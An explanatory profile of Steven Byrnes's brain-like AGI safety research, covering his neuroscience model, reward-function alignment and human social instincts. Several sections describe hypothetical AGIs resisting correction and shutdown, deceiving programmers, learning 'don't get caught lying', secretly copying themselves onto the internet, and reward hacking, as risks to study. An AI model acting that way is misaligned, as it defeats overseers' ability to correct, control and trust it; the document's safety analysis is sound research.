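# Steven Byrnes on brain-like AGI safety and human social instincts

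## A physicist's model of the brain, 2019 to 2022

Steven Byrnes is a physicist turned AI safety researcher who works on what he calls brain-like AGI, a technology that does not yet exist. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do whatever people, and groups of people, can do with their minds. Byrnes gives the example of a system that founds a company and, over years, grows it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. A brain-like AGI would use the main learning and planning principles of the human brain, whether its builders copied them from neuroscience or found them independently. Byrnes regards it as a threat to prepare for, and he studies how people could use it safely if someone built it.

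Byrnes earned a PhD in physics at the University of California, Berkeley, and then worked as a physicist in academia and industry, according to a Foresight Institute seminar page. From 2015 to 2021 he worked at Draper, an engineering laboratory in Massachusetts. He started blogging about AGI safety as a hobby in 2019 and went full-time in 2021. The Astera Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit, later hired him to work remotely from the Boston area, he said in a talk in the *EAI Alignment Speaker Series*.

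His main statement is a series of 15 blog posts, "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety", which he published in 2022 and revised in July 2024 and January 2026. Nearly half of it is neuroscience. Byrnes built a single picture of the brain from other people's experiments, without doing new ones, and his claims range from textbook anatomy to guesses that he labels as guesses.

### Reinforcement learning in outline

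The model uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error against a score, called the reward. The reward function is the rule that computes this score, which for a chess program might be +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Since reward often arrives long after the choices that led to it, most such programs also learn a value function, an estimate of the reward still to come. If rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts distant rewards, then the value V(sₜ) of the situation sₜ is the expected sum rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ and so on. Temporal-difference (TD) learning estimates this value by repeatedly moving V(sₜ) a little towards rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁), the reward just received plus the program's own discounted estimate one step later. Over many games, the effect of a win spreads back from the final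 move towards the opening.

Some programs also have a model of what their actions would lead to, so they can simulate a move before making it, which is called model-based planning. In an "actor-critic" design, one component proposes actions and another, the critic, supplies the value estimate used to judge them. In the 2022 announcement *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, Byrnes claims that a brain-like AGI would resemble an actor-critic, model-based system in the respects that matter for safety. The one large difference, he says, is that its value function would have many outputs instead of one.

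### Learning from scratch

The model starts from a claim about which parts of the brain are useful at birth. In the second post of the series, *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (last revised in January 2026), Byrnes says a brain region learns from scratch if its first outputs help the animal no more often than chance, and become helpful only through learning within that animal's life. A neural network with random initial weights and a blank flash drive both fit this definition.

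Byrnes thinks the definition of learning from scratch covers the whole cortex, including the hippocampus; the "extended striatum", a large structure beneath the cortex; and the cerebellum. The amygdala falls partly under cortex and partly under striatum. Cortex and striatum make up about 80% of the human brain by volume, and the cerebellum about 10%. The parts he excludes are mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, which work from birth. His original 2022 post included the entire telencephalon, a forebrain structure, but in July 2024 he removed one of its parts, the pallidum.

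In Byrnes's account, genes supply the cortex's learning rules, large-scale wiring and learning rates, so it is not a blank slate. His claim would still hold if fifty thousand patches of cortex each had a different innate learning algorithm. He is also not siding with nurture against nature. He imagines a bird whose brainstem has an innate standard for good song but no instructions for singing it. The bird would learn to sing by trial and error, and its song would still be innate in any ordinary sense of the word.

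He gives several arguments. Newborns' movements seem to come mostly from below the cortex. He cites Blumberg and Adolph, who hold that cortical control of the eyes, face and limbs is absent at birth and emerges over the first year and beyond. The cortex also looks much the same all over, though one patch ends up handling vision and another language, which makes sense if a single learning algorithm receives different inputs in different places. The cerebellum has some 50 billion granule cells, which seem to mix incoming signals at random on a small scale. A genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly specify each connection, and whatever receives the randomly mixed signals has to learn how to use them.

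Byrnes acknowledges that this evidence is inconclusive. Researchers dispute cortical uniformity. The evidence that the wiring is random comes from fruit flies, and he is unsure whether the same is true of vertebrates. Newborns are also hard to study. Two respected books report as fact that babies imitate a protruding tongue, though researchers have contested this for decades, and a three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds in which to learn. Byrnes is most convinced by the fact that he has spent years explaining facts of psychology under this assumption without getting stuck. That gives him a reason to continue, but it should persuade other people less, since an ingenious theorist can explain a lot with a wrong assumption.

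### Two subsystems

The third post, *Two subsystems: Learning & Steering* (also revised in January 2026), calls the more than 90% of the brain that learns from scratch the Learning Subsystem, and the rest the Steering Subsystem. Byrnes compares the contents of the Steering Subsystem to the "business logic" in tax software, such as the lines of code that attach a certain form if the company is in Texas. The brain's rules include making goosebumps when cold and, when undernourished, feeling hungry, cutting fertility and starting to reward the cortex for getting food. Some of these rules work without help from the cortex. In mice, a brainstem circuit that detects an incoming bird connects directly to another that makes them run.

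The Steering Subsystem also trains the Learning Subsystem, mainly by sending it rewards. Byrnes calls the components of this reward function innate drives. He uses them to explain why a squirrel's cortex learns squirrel things and a human's learns human things, even though the two run similar algorithms.

This arrangement explains why mammals process vision twice, in the visual cortex and in the superior colliculus of the brainstem, and why they have two systems for taste. Byrnes thinks any competent designer would include this duplication, which the neuroscientist David Linden has cited as an example of evolution's clumsy engineering. The visual cortex learns its own patterns, so the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons, if any, will come to represent a swooping bird. An innate reaction to birds therefore needs a detector that does not learn from scratch.

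In Byrnes's model, both subsystems are at least half a billion years old, and both have grown. The model may remind readers of the "triune brain" theory of the 1960s and 1970s, which put a rational cortex on top of a lizard brain. Byrnes calls that theory rubbish, because the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all its supposed layers.

### Thoughts and how the brain judges them

The same problem arises for anything a person learns to care about, such as debt, exams or soy sauce, because the hypothalamus has no representation of these things. Byrnes has to explain how learned ideas can set off innate reactions, and the mechanism he proposes has three parts.

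The Thought Generator, mainly the cortex, uses its learned model of the world to produce thoughts. A thought is everything on the animal's mind at that moment, including what it sees, what it is doing, and what it plans and expects. The Thought Assessors are hundreds of learned predictors, which Byrnes places in the extended striatum. Each takes the current thought as input and sends the Steering Subsystem a single number, such as how strongly the thought implies that salt is coming. The Steering Subsystem combines those numbers with the state of the body and issues valence, a signal that marks the thought as good or bad. The brain discards bad thoughts and keeps good ones, and the animal performs any action that a good thought involves.

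In 2023 Byrnes wrote a separate series on valence, a word he uses for something closer to motivation than to pleasure. For example, walking across the room to a shelf may have no appeal in itself, but the whole thought "walking over to get the candy" has positive valence, so the person walks. After enough repetitions the walk acquires positive valence of its own, and the person may drift towards the shelf without thinking of candy.

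One Thought Assessor predicts valence and serves as the critic in an actor-critic system. Byrnes guesses that it takes up about a fifth of the extended striatum in rodents. The other Thought Assessors, which he calls visceral predictors, are tiny by comparison.

Thought Assessors learn by supervised learning, in which every mistake comes with the right answer. *The short-term predictor*, the fourth post (revised in January 2026), introduces the basic unit with the example of a golfer who often gets hit in the face half a second after someone shouts "Fore!". Context lines carry signals to the unit about what is going on. A supervisor line fires when the blow lands, and an output line triggers a flinch. The unit strengthens the synapses of any context line that tends to fire about 0.3 seconds before the supervisor line. After repeated blows, the shout alone triggers the flinch.

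A third of a second is too short for most purposes, so the fifth post, *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning*, puts the unit in a loop. Its toy example is the signal to make digestive enzymes. Production should begin before the food arrives. A hardwired circuit controls a switch with two settings. On "defer to predictor", the body makes enzymes if the predictor's output calls for them. On "override", the hardwired circuit sets the signal itself, turning enzymes on when the animal is actually eating and off when production has run for a long time and no food has come. In either setting, the final signal also returns to the predictor as its supervisory signal.

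The loop changes how the predictor is trained. Let p(t) be the predictor's output, g(t) the hardwired circuit's output and δ the fraction of a second that the predictor looks ahead. Learning pushes p(t) towards g(t+δ) if the switch will be on override at that moment, and towards p(t+δ) if it will not. In the second case, the predictor learns from its own next prediction, as in TD learning. So the first meals train the predictor to fire just before the first bite. That earlier firing then becomes the target for the moment before it, and eventually the predictor fires during the walk to the kitchen. All the ground truth comes from the overrides. With the switch on "defer" and nothing changing, the predictor's target is its own output, so it has no error to learn from.

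### The salt-starved rats

Byrnes's favourite test case is a salt experiment from Robinson and Berridge's *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”* (2013). They put twelve rats in a chamber where a metal lever sometimes slid out of the wall with a sound. A tube then delivered a pulse of salt water, three times as salty as the ocean, straight into the rat's mouth. A different lever appeared before sugar water, and nothing was delivered after a control lever. The rats quickly learned to turn away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

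One night, after at least 50 pairings of lever and liquid, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that induce a craving for salt. The rats had never craved salt before, and strong salt had always tasted disgusting to them. The next day the levers came out again, this time with no liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, gripped, sniffed and nibbled it, and they pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and ignored the control. Some days later, when their sodium was back to normal, the salt lever regained some of its repulsiveness.

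Byrnes mistakenly writes that the rats changed almost instantly upon injection. The drugs had all night to work, and the rats changed instantly when they first saw the lever. This error doesn't undermine his argument. Twelve animals is a small sample, but nearly all of them switched, and the finding has precedents. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge, Tindell and colleagues, 2009) describes earlier studies in which salt-hungry rats sought out a sour or bitter taste that had once accompanied salt.

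A program that learns its rewards only from experience would fail this test, because the lever's learned value was negative and nothing had happened to raise it. In *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, a post of November 2020, Byrnes proposed that a hardwired circuit rewards the cortex for thinking of salt when the body lacks it. He considered three ways such a circuit could detect a thought about salt. The cortex might emit a prediction for every input it receives, including the taste of salt, but he had found no independent evidence of that. It might be rewarded for reporting a salty taste, but then it could learn to report one whenever the body lacked salt, whatever the animal was thinking. He preferred a separate module that learns which patterns of cortical activity come just before a salty taste, an idea that became the Thought Assessor.

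In the finished model, the brainstem detects salt on the tongue through its own taste system during training, and this signal trains the salt assessor to fire at the thought of the lever. When the lever appears on the test day, the salt assessor fires exactly as before, but the rat is now short of salt. The Steering Subsystem has an innate rule that expected salt is good when the body is short of it, so it issues positive valence instead of negative, and the rat goes to the lever and nibbles it. The nibbling achieves nothing, because the lever never controlled the salt. Byrnes attributes it to the strangeness of the set-up, in which liquid arrives whatever the animal does and there is no sensible action to take.

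In Robinson and Berridge's formula, the brain instead adds a term, log κ, to the learned reward for the cue. κ is a gain factor that depends on the state of the brain. When κ is 1, the learned value is unchanged, and in salt hunger κ grows until a negative value turns positive. Their account overlaps with Byrnes's, because they also say that the rat must draw on a sensory memory of saltiness, separate from any memory of how good or bad it was, and a salt assessor would supply one. They measured a marker of recent activity in the brains of other rats and found the largest rise, 1,700%, in the nucleus accumbens, which Byrnes counts as part of the extended striatum. That result is compatible with his model but does not show that the decisive rule sits in the hypothalamus or brainstem, as his model requires.

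Byrnes has since marked the 2020 post as deprecated, and he directs readers to *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (June 2024), which compares the salt result with one that seems to contradict it. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty and disconnected both devices. The thirsty rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, unless they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. The salt-starved rats seemed not to need comparable experience.

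Byrnes answers that a change in the body can alter behaviour by two routes. The valence predictor can learn from experience that sugar water is good when thirsty, which works even for distant goals. Or the Steering Subsystem can respond differently to an unchanged visceral prediction, which needs no experience but fails if the outcome is more than a few moments away. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds, right up to the squirt, whereas the sugar-water rats had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. Balleine's early work fits this account. Rats trained hungry and tested full kept pressing the lever but did not open the flap, as if the food lost its appeal only once they were close to it.

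Robinson and Berridge had noticed the same contrast in 2013, but they attributed it to the presence of a distinctive cue, whereas Byrnes attributes it to delay. An experiment that varied the delay and kept the cue fixed could help separate these explanations. Byrnes acknowledges that the difference might instead lie between salt and sugar, or that the rats might have been slightly short of salt at some point while eating slightly salty feed, in which case the valence predictor alone could have produced the result. In January 2026 he added that his section on delay was oversimplified, at least for humans. The salt experiment shows that a brain can revalue a learned cue without new experience of the outcome, but the role of Thought Assessors in this process is Byrnes's inference.

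### The case against learning from scratch

Many researchers would reject the model's first step. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker think evolution equipped the mind with specialised modules, and some would put these in the cortex. Others speak of "evolutionary pretraining", meaning that the cortex is a learning system that evolution has already partly trained. In his 2019 paper "A critique of pure learning", Anthony Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning algorithms, and that animals learn so fast because their brains have highly structured wiring at birth.

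Byrnes replies that Zador's argument treats the brain as a single system. If the brainstem and hypothalamus hold the innate behaviour, an animal can be competent at birth while its cortex is still useless. He replied to Pinker in 2020 that an adult brain may well contain something like a navigation module or a diet module, but as a product of learning. He also admitted that he could not imagine how learned content would fit into a prebuilt framework, which is a weak argument because someone else may be able to.

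A reader pressed him harder in the comments under *The short-term predictor*, citing newborn Virginia opossums. After a gestation of 11 to 13 days, they climb into the mother's pouch and compete with their littermates to latch on to one of her 13 teats. This behavior seems too complex for a reflex, and it seems to happen too early to be learned. Byrnes answered that infant rats still suckle normally after surgeons remove their cortex, and that the opossums might only need to follow a smell and turn at obstacles. The rat evidence supports him, though those rats kept their striatum and cerebellum.

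The same reader suggested a compromise, in which genes set a few of the predictor's starting connections so that it works a little from birth and then improves. Byrnes bets against this for humans. He concedes that it would make "learning from scratch" false, but says that nothing important in the series would change. He is probably right, because the later argument depends on genes being unable to locate most of the concepts an adult will have, and a few preset connections would not change that. A cortex with rich innate concepts, such as concepts of other people's minds, would damage the argument far more.

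### How the model was received

Byrnes says few neuroscientists even ask which parts of the brain learn from scratch, and he considers a little-noticed 2017 book by George Ellis and Mark Solms the closest match to his own view. The neuroscience podcast Brain Inspired did devote an episode to the series in October 2022. The warmest reception came in *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, which calls the model "a remarkable synthesis of the neuroscience literature". The essay's author had been arguing since 2016 that evolution built many specialised training signals into the brain, and so already agreed with most of the model.

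The essay cites a 2023 study of the mouse brain that found a disproportionate share of its cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where a large stock of hand-built rules ought to be. It also cites work from other laboratories that found hypothalamic circuits in mice for loneliness and mating. In songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the tutor's song, so reward can depend on an internal comparison. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which serve different compartments of a learning centre, much as a brain with many assessors would require.

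These findings make a complicated, innate Steering Subsystem quite believable. They give less support to the Thought Assessors, whose number, location and two-way switch remain Byrnes's proposals. The songbird and fly results show only that brains can do things of this general kind. According to the Asterisk essay, the theory is "far from validated in its details", and proper tests would probably take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

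### Brain-like AGI as a threat model

Byrnes built the model for AGI safety research, not for neuroscientists. He thinks engineers could build a brain-like AGI long before anyone understands the brain as a whole, because a learning algorithm is far simpler than what it learns. He finds it hard to believe that a collection of special-purpose mechanisms could have invented quantum mechanics, which resembles nothing in our ancestors' lives. In the post on learning from scratch, he does not rule out that researchers will understand the learning parts well enough within five years, or that they will need a hundred. He deliberately leaves the details of the algorithms out of the series and wishes everyone would stop working on them until safety research has caught up.

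Byrnes worries about the other subsystem. A working AGI would need some innate drives, probably including curiosity, at least early in its training, but not the drives behind compassion or guilt. He points to high-functioning sociopaths, who seem to lack some of the usual social instincts yet understand the world well. Developers could leave those instincts out and install a drive to increase a company's bank balance. In *Two subsystems*, he calls AGIs with inhuman and dangerous motives the default outcome unless people work to prevent it.

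Good intentions would not be enough to prevent it, because the machine would learn its concepts from scratch. A programmer who wants the machine to cure Alzheimer's disease has to refer to that goal somewhere in the code. But the concept of Alzheimer's would lie in a huge, unlabelled structure that the machine had built, and early in training the concept would not exist. Evolution had the same problem. No gene can attach positive valence to the idea of having many descendants, because no gene can specify which neurons will represent that idea, and some people never form it.

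## Reward functions and the alignment problem, 2022 to 2025

Byrnes describes the technical alignment problem as how to build an AGI with the motivations its designers intended, such as caring about curing Alzheimer's disease. This definition leaves open what the designers should intend, so an AGI that wanted only to design a better solar cell would count as aligned if its designers intended that. Other researchers reserve "aligned" for an AI that does what its supervisor wants, or one that shares humanity's values.

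In *The technical alignment problem*, the tenth post of his series (March 2022, revised in January 2026), Byrnes splits the problem in two. Outer alignment means the reward function gives high scores when the AGI is doing what its designers wanted. Inner alignment means the value function's advance assessment of a plan matches the reward that plan would bring.

### Loopholes

Outer alignment fails when the reward function has a loophole. A program trained to play Tetris learned to survive forever by pausing the game. In the racing game Coast Runners, a boat scored points by spinning in circles while on fire instead of following the course. Byrnes sees no principled line between a loophole and a clever solution the programmer hadn't thought of, so a program that can find clever solutions can also find loopholes.

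Byrnes's clearest example of an inner failure is people who refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Their reward function would score the drug highly, but they act on their value function, which scores the plan badly. An alcoholic who takes disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, goes further and in effect edits their reward function. This is sensible from the person's point of view, but a programmer who wrote a reward function to control a machine would be alarmed if the machine did the same.

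Byrnes says that understanding a goal is different from adopting it, so a smarter machine would understand what its programmers meant but might not want to do it. He borrows a thought experiment from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which aliens reveal that they created us, meant us to eat our children, and have come to fix the mistake. We would understand what they intended and still fight them. Programmers could try to build an AGI that wants to do what they mean, but they would have to write code that produces this motivation, and that code could have loopholes too.

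### From a wrong goal to a dangerous one

Wrong goals are dangerous when they involve what Byrnes calls consequentialist preferences, which are preferences about the future state of the world, especially weeks or more ahead. An agent with such preferences has reasons to stay switched on, keep its goal, and gather money and influence, whatever it ultimately wants. Suppose an AGI wants to cure cancer and sees its programmer open her laptop to give it another goal. The AGI expects that letting her do so would make a cure less likely, so the thought gets negative valence and the AGI drops it. The thought of tricking her gets positive valence. The AGI doesn't need a survival instinct for this, just as a sick and exhausted novelist doesn't need one to be determined to live until the book is finished.

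Byrnes argues that an AGI without social drives would not come to care about people by living among them. He thinks people often assume otherwise because their own social instincts mislead them. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (April 2025), he imagines someone watching Ahmed queue for ice cream. An observer without social drives would learn that queuing leads to ice cream, and would learn what Ahmed wants, but would not want to join him or see him happy. Most people feel some pull to fit in, which Byrnes attributes to their innate reward function. An AGI whose reward function lacked anything similar would treat people's feelings as facts to use in planning.

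Programmers already handle misbehaving agents with what Byrnes calls "the usual agent debugging loop". They train an agent, see what it does, switch it off if they don't like the result, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. Byrnes expects this to keep working, and to keep making money, for quite a while, but to fail once an agent plans well enough to treat its programmers' corrections as an obstacle. Just as people pack a lunch when they expect the cafeteria to be closed, an agent that expects its programmers to shut it down for misbehaving would hide its intentions and copy itself elsewhere. The claim is hard to test because Byrnes and an optimist would predict the same successes up to that point.

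### Mixed preferences

Byrnes does not think this outcome is inevitable. Developers could try to build an AGI with no consequentialist preferences, but he expects it to achieve little and to lose out to a less cautious company's product. He also rejects the view that any powerful AGI must have only consequentialist preferences. People care about future results and also about how they act now, and societies of such people invented language, science and the global economy. A brain-like AGI might have a similar mix of preferences, though he says someone still has to work out how.

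The mixture matters because it might allow corrigibility, a term Byrnes uses broadly to mean that an AGI wants people to stay informed, in control and able to switch it off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, thinks consequentialist preferences conflict with corrigibility. Byrnes has argued since 2021 that an agent could stably have both.

Under the 2025 post *Foom & Doom 2*, a commenter replied that Byrnes had oversimplified Yudkowsky, who might well accept that an AGI could start with mixed preferences. The commenter was more convinced by the argument that an agent reflecting on its mixed motives will end up with only the consequentialist ones. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes lists this among the failure modes he has spent a long time thinking about. Human history shows that a mixture of motives can be powerful, but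 it is weaker evidence that the mixture would last in an AGI that could edit itself, because people cannot rewrite their own brains.

Even a successful design would have to go through a transition that Byrnes calls terrifying. Early in training, the AGI's motives are random, and it is safe only because it is too incompetent to interfere with its own training. By the time it is competent enough to interfere, it is safe only if it has come to endorse being corrected.

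### Two paths

*Two paths forward*, the twelfth post in Byrnes's series (revised in January 2026), describes two broad approaches to AGI safety. On the "Controlled AGI" path, designers choose a particular goal, such as obeying a supervisor or designing a solar cell without side effects, and try to install it, perhaps using the reward function, interpretability (methods for reading what a network is computing) or other tools. On the "Social-instinct AGI" path, they work out the innate drives behind human compassion and morality and install an edited version, probably without schadenfreude and the lust for power. They wouldn't know exactly what motivations the AGI would end up with, so their confidence would rest on understanding the process that formed them.

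Byrnes recommends pursuing both Controlled AGI and AGI with social instincts, since designers could combine them and nobody knows whether either will work. He is more hopeful about social instincts because humans show that such drives can produce decent behaviour, while nature has no example of a Controlled AGI.

Humans are a limited guide to how an AGI would behave, because it would probably have no human body or childhood and its designers would probably copy human drives incompletely. Besides observing people, the designers would need a theory of how drives and experience combine to form moral intuitions, which Byrnes describes as a whole textbook that nobody has written.

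Byrnes argues that developers could not rely on a loving upbringing alone to make a brain-like AGI safe. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees kindly, and some of those cases have ended in severed limbs. A brain-like AGI would also keep learning after it left its training environment, so Byrnes expects its reward function and the real world to shape its long-run behaviour more than its childhood would. Such an upbringing would also be a commercial disadvantage. An AGI running a thousand times faster than a brain could gain 20 years of experience in a week, but thousands of hours of conversation with real people would take much longer, so competitors who skipped the conversations would finish first. Byrnes suggests that the AGI might learn mostly by watching sped-up videos of people, though he doesn't know whether that would work.

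### The mediocre plan

Byrnes worked out one version of the Controlled AGI path in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023). He begins with the example of a person whose greatest idol says that the moon is the best thing in the world. That person may start collecting moon cards, volunteer as an astronaut and oppose any villain who wants to blow up the moon.

In Byrnes's model, the valence of the concept "moon" has gone up, and thoughts that include it inherit some of that valence. As a simple approximation, he treats a thought's valence as a weighted average of the valences of its parts, Σwᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is the valence of each part and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. A poster of the moon therefore becomes more attractive than a poster of something else. The thought of destroying the moon has the opposite sign, which Byrnes attributes to the moon going from present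 to absent.

The plan would do the same to an AGI. Developers would first train it until it understands human language well enough to have a concept of human flourishing. To find that concept, they might show it videos and record which artificial neurons are active when someone says "human flourishing". They would then use interpretability to check that they have found the concept and not, for example, the concept of a person saying those words in a video. They would edit the value function to give the concept a very high valence, perhaps setting everything else to zero. An AGI with no other values would probably be incompetent, so the ordinary learning algorithm would then attach some valence to useful steps such as recharging its battery.

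Byrnes chose the concept of human flourishing over "I am being helpful and corrigible" partly because developers could more easily locate it in the AGI's neurons. An AGI can learn the concept of flourishing by watching people. To find the neurons for its own sincere helpfulness, developers would have to catch it being sincere, and they couldn't tell from its actions whether it was.

The timing might go wrong, since the AGI must understand the concept before it becomes able and willing to resist the edit. A larger problem is that "human flourishing" is a loose bundle of associations, and no future world will match it exactly. An AGI looking for the best match might stop human society from ever changing, or even replace real people with an endless game of The Sims. One precaution would be to force the valence negative whenever the AGI's concepts seem to be breaking down. If this left the AGI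 too cautious to do anything, developers would presumably relax the precaution until the AGI became useful, and the remaining caution might not be enough.

Byrnes does not expect the AGI to fool itself into thinking that people are flourishing, because it would judge a plan for self-deception by its current values. Similarly, someone who loves the moon wouldn't choose to be tricked into mistaking a paper circle on the ceiling for it. A commenter objected that people do settle for such substitutes. Some bodybuilders inject synthol to imitate muscle, and people who value harmony often just avoid conflict, which makes the conflict harder to solve. Byrnes replied that bodybuilders have many different motives, so those who use synthol may never have wanted real muscle. The commenter's stronger point is that someone who already takes the paper circle for the moon will also use their current values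 to reject correction, so judging plans by current values protects a badly chosen concept as much as a good one.

*We have promising alignment plans with low taxes*, an essay by another writer, calls the mediocre plan one of the two most specific and practical it found. Byrnes was less enthusiastic, saying in 2023 that he didn't know whether the plan would lead to a good future, and by August 2025 he had become more pessimistic. In his review of 2025, *My AGI safety research*, he still counted it as an example of one of his two general approaches to alignment.

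### "Don't get caught"

The Social-instinct path depends on finding a good reward function. Byrnes explained why the usual kind would be inadequate in response to "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), by the reinforcement learning pioneers David Silver and Richard Sutton. Silver and Sutton predict that AI agents will become superhuman by learning mainly from their own experience. In their proposal, a neural network would turn each user's request into a reward. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. Users would also report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the reward to correct any misalignment.

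Byrnes agrees that such agents may be the future of AI, but he thinks the proposed reward would make them callous. An agent could raise the fitness score by forcing its user to exercise on pain of death, drugging the user to sleep, or attaching the step counter to a paint shaker. User feedback would catch early, clumsy versions of these tricks, but the agent could also obtain that feedback by force. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (August 2025), he gives the example of an agent that kidnaps people's families to get positive ratings. Silver and Sutton's correction mechanism is a form of the debugging loop and has the same weakness.

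Byrnes calls a reward function behaviorist if it depends only on the agent's outward behaviour and the state of the world, and not on what the agent is thinking. Almost every reward function in the field is behaviorist, including those developers use to make chatbots polite. Byrnes says he was long confused about whether such rewards would make a brain-like AGI scheme, that is, pretend to cooperate while looking for a chance to seize power. He worked through the question in *Self-dialogue* (February 2025) and gave a shorter, firmer answer that July in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*.

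If developers punish an AI for lying, they will miss some lies, so honesty will sometimes bring less reward than a lie would have. The rule "don't get caught lying" therefore fits the AI's reward history better than "don't lie", and the value function drifts towards it. Byrnes expects the AI to generalise from small, deniable offences to large ones. In his main example, it would love to send a secret copy of itself onto the internet to gain money and power, because a powerful ally outside the laboratory would help with almost any goal.

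Byrnes admits that this argument is not conclusive, since reinforcement learning often misses the highest-scoring strategy, and he answers eight objections. One is that developers could tempt the AI with fake opportunities to misbehave and punish it for taking them. Byrnes compares the AI to a prisoner who has been caught escaping several times. If a riot left the guards dead and the gate open, the prisoner would still leave, because punishment had only taught him which escapes fail. Another objection is that learning algorithms favour simple rules, and "follow the rules" is simpler than a rule with exceptions. Byrnes answers that current programs can already learn exceptions that help predict reward, such as that Pac-Man's ghosts are dangerous except when they turn blue.

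Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected in the comments that developers reward actions over a limited period, so an AI should want power only if that power is useful within the period. Byrnes replied that this limit does not apply to agents that can imagine distant consequences, and gave the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a 30-year career plan.

Shah also argued that AI assistants could supervise the training without being perfect, as long as the trained AI couldn't systematically exploit their mistakes. He accused Byrnes of assuming that hostile AIs would be flawless while helpful ones would be deeply flawed. Byrnes rewrote that part of the post, conceding that assistants might keep an AI from sliding very far. He still thinks the AI would want to escape if it were certain of getting away with it, just as a child who enjoys climbing trees may sincerely want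 to go to outer space.

His claim is therefore about what the AI would want, and leaves open whether it would ever get the chance to act on it. The claim depends most on the step from small, undetected cheating to a desire for world power, which Byrnes supports with analogies rather than experiments. The prisoner analogy is poor because the prisoner wanted freedom before anyone punished him, whereas developers hope to shape an AI's desires from the start. The child analogy is better, since a thrill at small heights does grow into a wish for greater ones. It shows that such generalisation can happen, but doesn't establish that every behaviorist reward will cause it.

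Another commenter asked whether the same argument would defeat a non-behaviorist reward, meaning one that depends on the AI's thoughts, since the AI could learn to fake the internal sign of sincerity. Byrnes partly agreed. He thinks curiosity, which is a reward of this type, makes alignment harder. He regards non-behaviorist rewards as necessary but not sufficient if developers use reinforcement learning at all.

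### Too much sculpting or too little

*Perils* treats the same problem as a question of when to stop training. Byrnes distinguishes two learning algorithms in a brain-like AGI. One updates its beliefs, as when someone learns that the capital of Uganda is Kampala. The other updates its desires, as when someone tries a new activity, enjoys it and wants to do it again. The second algorithm brings the AGI's desires ever closer to the reward function, including its loopholes, a process Byrnes calls over-sculpting.

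If developers switched off the first algorithm, the AGI couldn't learn anything new about the world. They could switch off or limit the second, and the mediocre plan does this to protect the desire it installs. But this leads to under-sculpting, in which the AGI has to apply old desires to a world it now understands differently, and nothing corrects it if it does so badly. In the tenth post, Byrnes imagines an AGI that is scrupulously helpful for seven years, then reads a philosophy book, becomes convinced that everything has a mind, and stops valuing humans above rocks.

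The AGI might also prevent updates to its own desires. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to start desiring cigarettes, and an AGI could similarly avoid experiences that would change its desires, or edit its own learning rates. Developers would welcome this if the AGI's desires were already good, but otherwise they could no longer correct them.

An AGI could suffer from both problems at once, so there may be no safe amount of training between them, despite what their names suggest. Byrnes thinks stopping all updates after a fixed time is too crude. He sees more promise in selective updating, which he thinks human compassion already uses. The brain learns to recognise other people's feelings when people are present, and it does not unlearn this when they are absent. That is why someone can refuse to harm distant aliens whom nobody will ever meet, even for personal benefit and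 with no risk of discovery. Byrnes offers this as part of the reason his argument about scheming fails for most humans, but he proposes no complete solution.

### Pope and Belrose's reply from the brain

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose drew a much more hopeful lesson from human beings in their essay "AI is easy to control" (2023). They argued that developers can test an AI in millions of situations and directly alter its internal workings, which no parent or government can do with people. The human reward system has to fit in the genome, so its signals must be simple and easy to trick, yet it reliably gives people empathy for their friends and attachment to their children. Pope and Belrose concluded that similarly simple reward functions, combined with learning, could align at least a human-level AI.

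Byrnes accepts much of this. He too thinks that the parts of the human reward function that matter for alignment are not very complicated, and his hopes for Social-instinct AGI depend on it. But he objects that the reward function must be the right one, and that a simple reward for profit or exam results would not make an AGI kind. He also doubts that developers can solve this with a larger reward model trained on human judgements, because such models give strange answers in unfamiliar situations, and a capable agent would search for the answers that gave it the most reward.

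Direct access to an AI's internals is an advantage, and the mediocre plan would be impossible without it. But developers still have to know which concept to edit and how the AGI will apply it later. Pope and Belrose have shown that the reward problem probably has a simple solution, since evolution found one. Byrnes replies that nobody yet knows what that solution is.

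## How human social instincts might work, 2022 to 2025

Byrnes has been looking for that solution since 2019, and he says he taught himself neuroscience largely to find it. The difficulty is that, in his model of the brain, a drive to care about people would have to be in the Steering Subsystem, but everything a person knows about other people is in the cortex, which learned it from scratch.

He calls this the symbol grounding problem and described it in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (April 2022), the thirteenth post of his series. The 2024 edition of *My AGI safety research* gives "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184" as an example of what the cortex's unlabelled knowledge might look like. If Jun told a man that Xiu thought he was cute, the man would feel something quite different than if the admirer were Fang, although his brain builds both thoughts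 from the same kinds of data.

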